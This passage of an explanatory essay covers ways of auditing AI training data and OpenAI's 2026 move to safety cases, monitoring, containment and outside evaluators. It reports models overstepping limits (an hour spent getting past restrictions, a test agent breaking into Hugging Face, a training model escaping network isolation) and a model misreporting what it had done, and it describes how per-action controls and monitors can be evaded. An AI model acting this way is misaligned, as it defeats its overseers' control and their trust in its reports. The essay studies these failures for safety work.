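To say anything about safety, the developer would have to show several more things, first that the data is acceptable. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), is meant to help with this. After the developer has proved that it trained the model on the hidden data, auditors can ask it to calculate something about that data and prove the answer. An auditor might ask how many documents contain at least two of the 6,178 terms in O'Brien and colleagues' list. The count could be certain, but someone still has to decide whether the list covers everything dangerous.

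No theorem shows that a model trained on acceptable data will behave acceptably. *Deep Ignorance* found in experiments that removing text about a subject reduces small models' knowledge of it, but it tested only one subject. Data that looks harmless can also change how a model behaves, as with the lists of numbers that made a model prefer wolves.

A fine-tuning proof, like Ghitu and Wicker's certificates, doesn't cover the base model. VeriLoRA can show that a supplier trained the additional weights on a particular set of medical questions, but not whether the base model already had a backdoor.

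Users also need to know that they are getting the certified model, because a company could prove how it trained one set of weights and serve another. Proving that a response came from the committed weights is possible but slow. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens takes close to 15 minutes.

A training proof would still have uses other than proving safety. It could stop a developer from secretly using patient records it had promised to exclude, and it could give a medical-device manufacturer some of the records it lacks when building on software of unknown provenance.

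### Confidential audits

Letting a trusted auditor look at the data takes fewer resources. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer would hand over only the hashes in advance and load the full data and weights during the audit. The auditor could check that these match the hashes, run the memorisation tests and repeat a few segments of training, but would take away only the results.

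An auditor with this access could do much of what the public can do with Olmo 3. Liu and colleagues say that OLMoTrace works with any model whose provider has access to the full training data, so a closed developer could build the same kind of index and let the auditor search it. If the developer also provided some computing time, the auditor could train smaller models with and without a suspicious category of text.

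Special hardware can reduce how much the auditor has to see. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs a program and signs a statement of what it ran. It is fast, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area. Another option is to have several companies repeat the calculation and to investigate if their results differ. Xia and colleagues note that this works if at least one company is honest, but an outsider can't verify the result alone.

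Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone can check, an audit requires the public to trust the auditor. Only the auditor knows how thoroughly they searched, and an auditor paid by the developer may not want to search too hard. A regulator could choose the auditor or do the audit itself. The confidential master file that the FDA has proposed could include hashes of the training data and checkpoints, so that the FDA could check later that the developer was showing it the same data.

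For now, a confidential audit is the more practical choice for a large chatbot. The tests that don't require re-running the training would add about 1% to its cost, if they work as well on large models as on small ones. A full cryptographic proof would multiply the cost by at least 1,000. The auditor could report that the declared data fits the checkpoints and that searches for particular hazards found nothing, but could not rule out a few hundred undeclared documents or a trigger nobody thought to search for.

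## OpenAI's move from tests to safety cases in 2026

OpenAI can inspect its own training data and weights, but in 2026 its tests still missed new kinds of failure in one of its models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the failures, which appeared when staff started using a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI limited access to the model and monitored its work.

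### Failures the tests missed

When the new model ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually gave up and went back to the user. On one task, staff told it to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have stopped it, then followed the benchmark's rules. On another task, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve.

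Many of the usual safety controls check actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones. An accounts clerk can get around that kind of control by splitting a large payment into several small ones, each below the limit that needs a signature. OpenAI concluded that it also had to assess where a whole sequence of actions was leading.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this one to remember them better. A new monitor reviews the model's full sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

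Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

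A replay like this shows whether the safeguards would catch failures that have already happened, but it is weak evidence about new ones. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and says that testing must be combined with limited release, monitoring and the ability to pause.

### The training pauses

Until then, OpenAI's rules had mainly tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A model that reached High needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical needed them during development too. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework applied its risk assessments to models the company had released, and only in some cases to models its staff used internally.

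In July, OpenAI agents taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while researchers ran smaller ones to gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI now required such evidence throughout training.

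OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the whole sequence. If an alert suggests a serious breach, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

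On 20 September, another model in training got through a gap in its network isolation and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

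### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

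In this case the tests found a fault before release, and OpenAI acted on it, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A failed test is good evidence that a model is unsafe to release, but the July failures showed that a passed test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

### What OpenAI wants before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

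The guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor the model. Developers should, for example, track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which development must stop. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover how staff or customers use the finished model.

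卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes other rules about who decides whether a training run goes ahead. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to a senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if someone later finds a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security hole.

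By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A research model now has to pass a safety review before internal use and another before release. The public accounts describe what a safety case should contain but don't include a completed one, so outsiders can't yet judge how good OpenAI's are.

### Building a small safety case

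*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how safety cases could work for advanced models. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions in which the case holds). Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe unless the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

Suppose a company wants its programmers to use an AI agent, but worries that the agent might send confidential files outside the company. Its main claim is that the agent will do this fewer than five times a year. The context for this claim is one fixed version of the agent, used by 200 programmers for a total of 100,000 short tasks a year.

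| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to send files out in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | No attempts in 3,000 tasks drawn at random from last month's work | The agent recognised the test and behaved better than usual |
| The network blocks the attempts | Two weeks of simulated attacks, none successful | An administrator has since changed the settings |
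| A monitor catches the attempts in time to stop them | It caught 196 of 200 staged attempts | Real attempts may look less obvious than staged ones |
| Updates don't weaken these protections | The company reviews the case after every update | The supplier changes the agent without telling anyone |

The company also needs an argument that connects the evidence to the main claim. By the rule of three, the test supports an upper limit of about 100 attempts a year, with 95% confidence. If the monitor stops 98% of them, at most about two files a year get out even if the network blocks nothing, which meets the objective.

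But the calculation assumes that the monitor catches real attempts as often as staged ones. An agent that wants to send files out may also hide what it is doing. If the monitor misses every such attempt, the company has to rely on the network alone to stop up to 100 a year, and the only evidence that the network can do so is two weeks of simulated attacks. A reviewer should examine that assumption more closely than the arithmetic.

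Buhl and colleagues' own sketch sets a much stricter objective. The yearly probability that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people has to be below one in ten million. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from experience alone would take 30 million years of use without such an event. Buhl and colleagues instead argue that the model couldn't cause a disaster even if it tried, and they support this with tests of dangerous abilities. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvements, after which the developer has to write a new case.

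That argument gets harder to make as models improve. A developer can't argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills if its own tests suggest that those skills are critical. Buhl and colleagues expected developers of such models to argue that their safeguards work, or that their models won't use their abilities to cause a catastrophe. They also warned that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably.

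### How established industries do it

British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear plants in 1965, and engineers now also use them for military aircraft, offshore oil platforms and self-driving cars. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare this practice with early work on AI safety cases and argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method.

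Feakins and colleagues object mainly that most of this work starts too late. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and not just because its test flights didn't end in a crash. Aviation's process records document those decisions.

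They also found a claim in one published AI template that rested on evidence with no argument connecting the two. In the example above, that would mean citing the 3,000 clean tasks without explaining why next month's tasks should resemble last month's.

OpenAI's guidelines call for a safety case before training continues, which partly addresses the objection about timing. But they start at reinforcement learning, when the model has already learned from most of its training text. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case by stage like this because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, if a developer leaves weapons-related papers in the original text, everyone who later works on the model has to deal with what it learned from them.

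They give a short example of their own, in which a developer can't remove all weapons knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds further safeguards, and a named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Unlike a list of test scores, this process leaves a record of who accepted which risk.

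Their longer example is an argument that a model won't have a catastrophic impact. It covers two dangers: weapons knowledge and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Even a developer who fully controlled both would still have to argue that no other danger could cause a catastrophe. Thezvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which say developers should list the remaining risks.

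### Confirmation bias and self-assessment

A team that sets out to show that its model is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that mainly serves to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Greenblatt criticised safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects" and wanted developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a properly made safety case is to collect evidence about risks. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

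OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible response to confirmation bias, since its writer gets credit for finding faults. It does less to address the problem of a company judging itself, because the dissenter and the three people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, which loses time and money whenever it stops a run. OpenAI tries to counter this by including safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for each run.

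David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and said that the leading companies weren't being nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by Thezvi, quotes his view that the problem goes deeper than specific rules or new laws, and that the industry has to talk about its culture. Thezvi adds that people determined to game the rules will always manage it. A safety case is especially open to gaming because so much of it is judgement.

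The US government has so far left the decision to the companies. In October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise developers to work with independent auditors, and to start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

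### Putting a number on confidence

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world was "probably infeasible". It thought a safety case should still be clear and checkable, and should ideally give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Its own safety case sketches didn't give one. Feakins and colleagues found that the vast majority of analyses in this field use words rather than numbers.

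Without numbers, small doubts are easy to overlook. If a case depends on four sub-claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer may be only 80% sure that all four are true. Doubts about the argument itself can also outweigh a very low calculated risk. Suppose a developer calculates a one in ten million chance of disaster, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake that would make the real risk one in 1,000. This possible mistake alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, 100 times the calculated figure.

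British safety law offers a way to decide without an exact figure. A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest using this rule for AI, where even a tiny chance of human extinction would seem to count as an infinite harm. But no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

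### Inputs no one foresaw

The simplest way for a safety case to deal with unforeseen inputs is to limit the context it covers. If the programmers' agent is only for short tasks, the case doesn't cover a task that runs all week. This helps only if software stops people from giving the agent such a task.

Some safeguards work whatever the input. For example, a model with no internet connection can't send a file over the internet. Such safeguards are the strongest part of a safety case, and since the summer OpenAI has moved its frontier training to systems without live internet access. The September incident shows that the guarantee holds only as long as the isolation does. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its strongest models to attack its new defences and that they had found several weaknesses. Fixing those weaknesses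 strengthens the isolation but doesn't show that no others remain.

If prevention fails, the developer has to detect the failure in time. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the test. IT之家 reports that a new "Control Room" can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

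This kind of monitoring suits an agent that works for hours. It is much less useful for a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose in a single reply, because the patient may act on the answer before anyone reads the alert. A safety case for that chatbot would have to rely on preventing the wrong answer, and so would have to cover every possible prompt.

### What an outside reviewer can check

Reviewers can test containment or monitoring without the training data. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, each sent one researcher into OpenAI in July and August, with access to internal code, documents and some of the staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI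 says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this. Any safety case that relied on the monitor before the review would have had a flaw that OpenAI's staff had missed.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organisations can access checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims the evaluators will assess. The right-hand column gives the main thing a reviewer would need for each.

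| Claim | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Training didn't encourage the model to subvert its developers | Training data, reward rules and records of changes |
| Strong tests and simulated attacks don't bring out subversion | The model and its checkpoints |
| The model hasn't attempted subversion during internal use | Complete logs |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | The model's written reasoning and the monitoring system |

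A reviewer without the training data could still look for evidence against the last three claims. The claim about training is much harder to assess from outside, because many training histories could produce the same good behaviour in tests. Even reviewers with access to the data depend on OpenAI's records, since Choi and colleagues' method for verifying training data doesn't cover reinforcement learning. None of the four claims would rule out a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

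The public will see less than the reviewers do. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. Apollo has better terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

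At the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every company should have to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base those levels largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that they left open who would enforce them. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.
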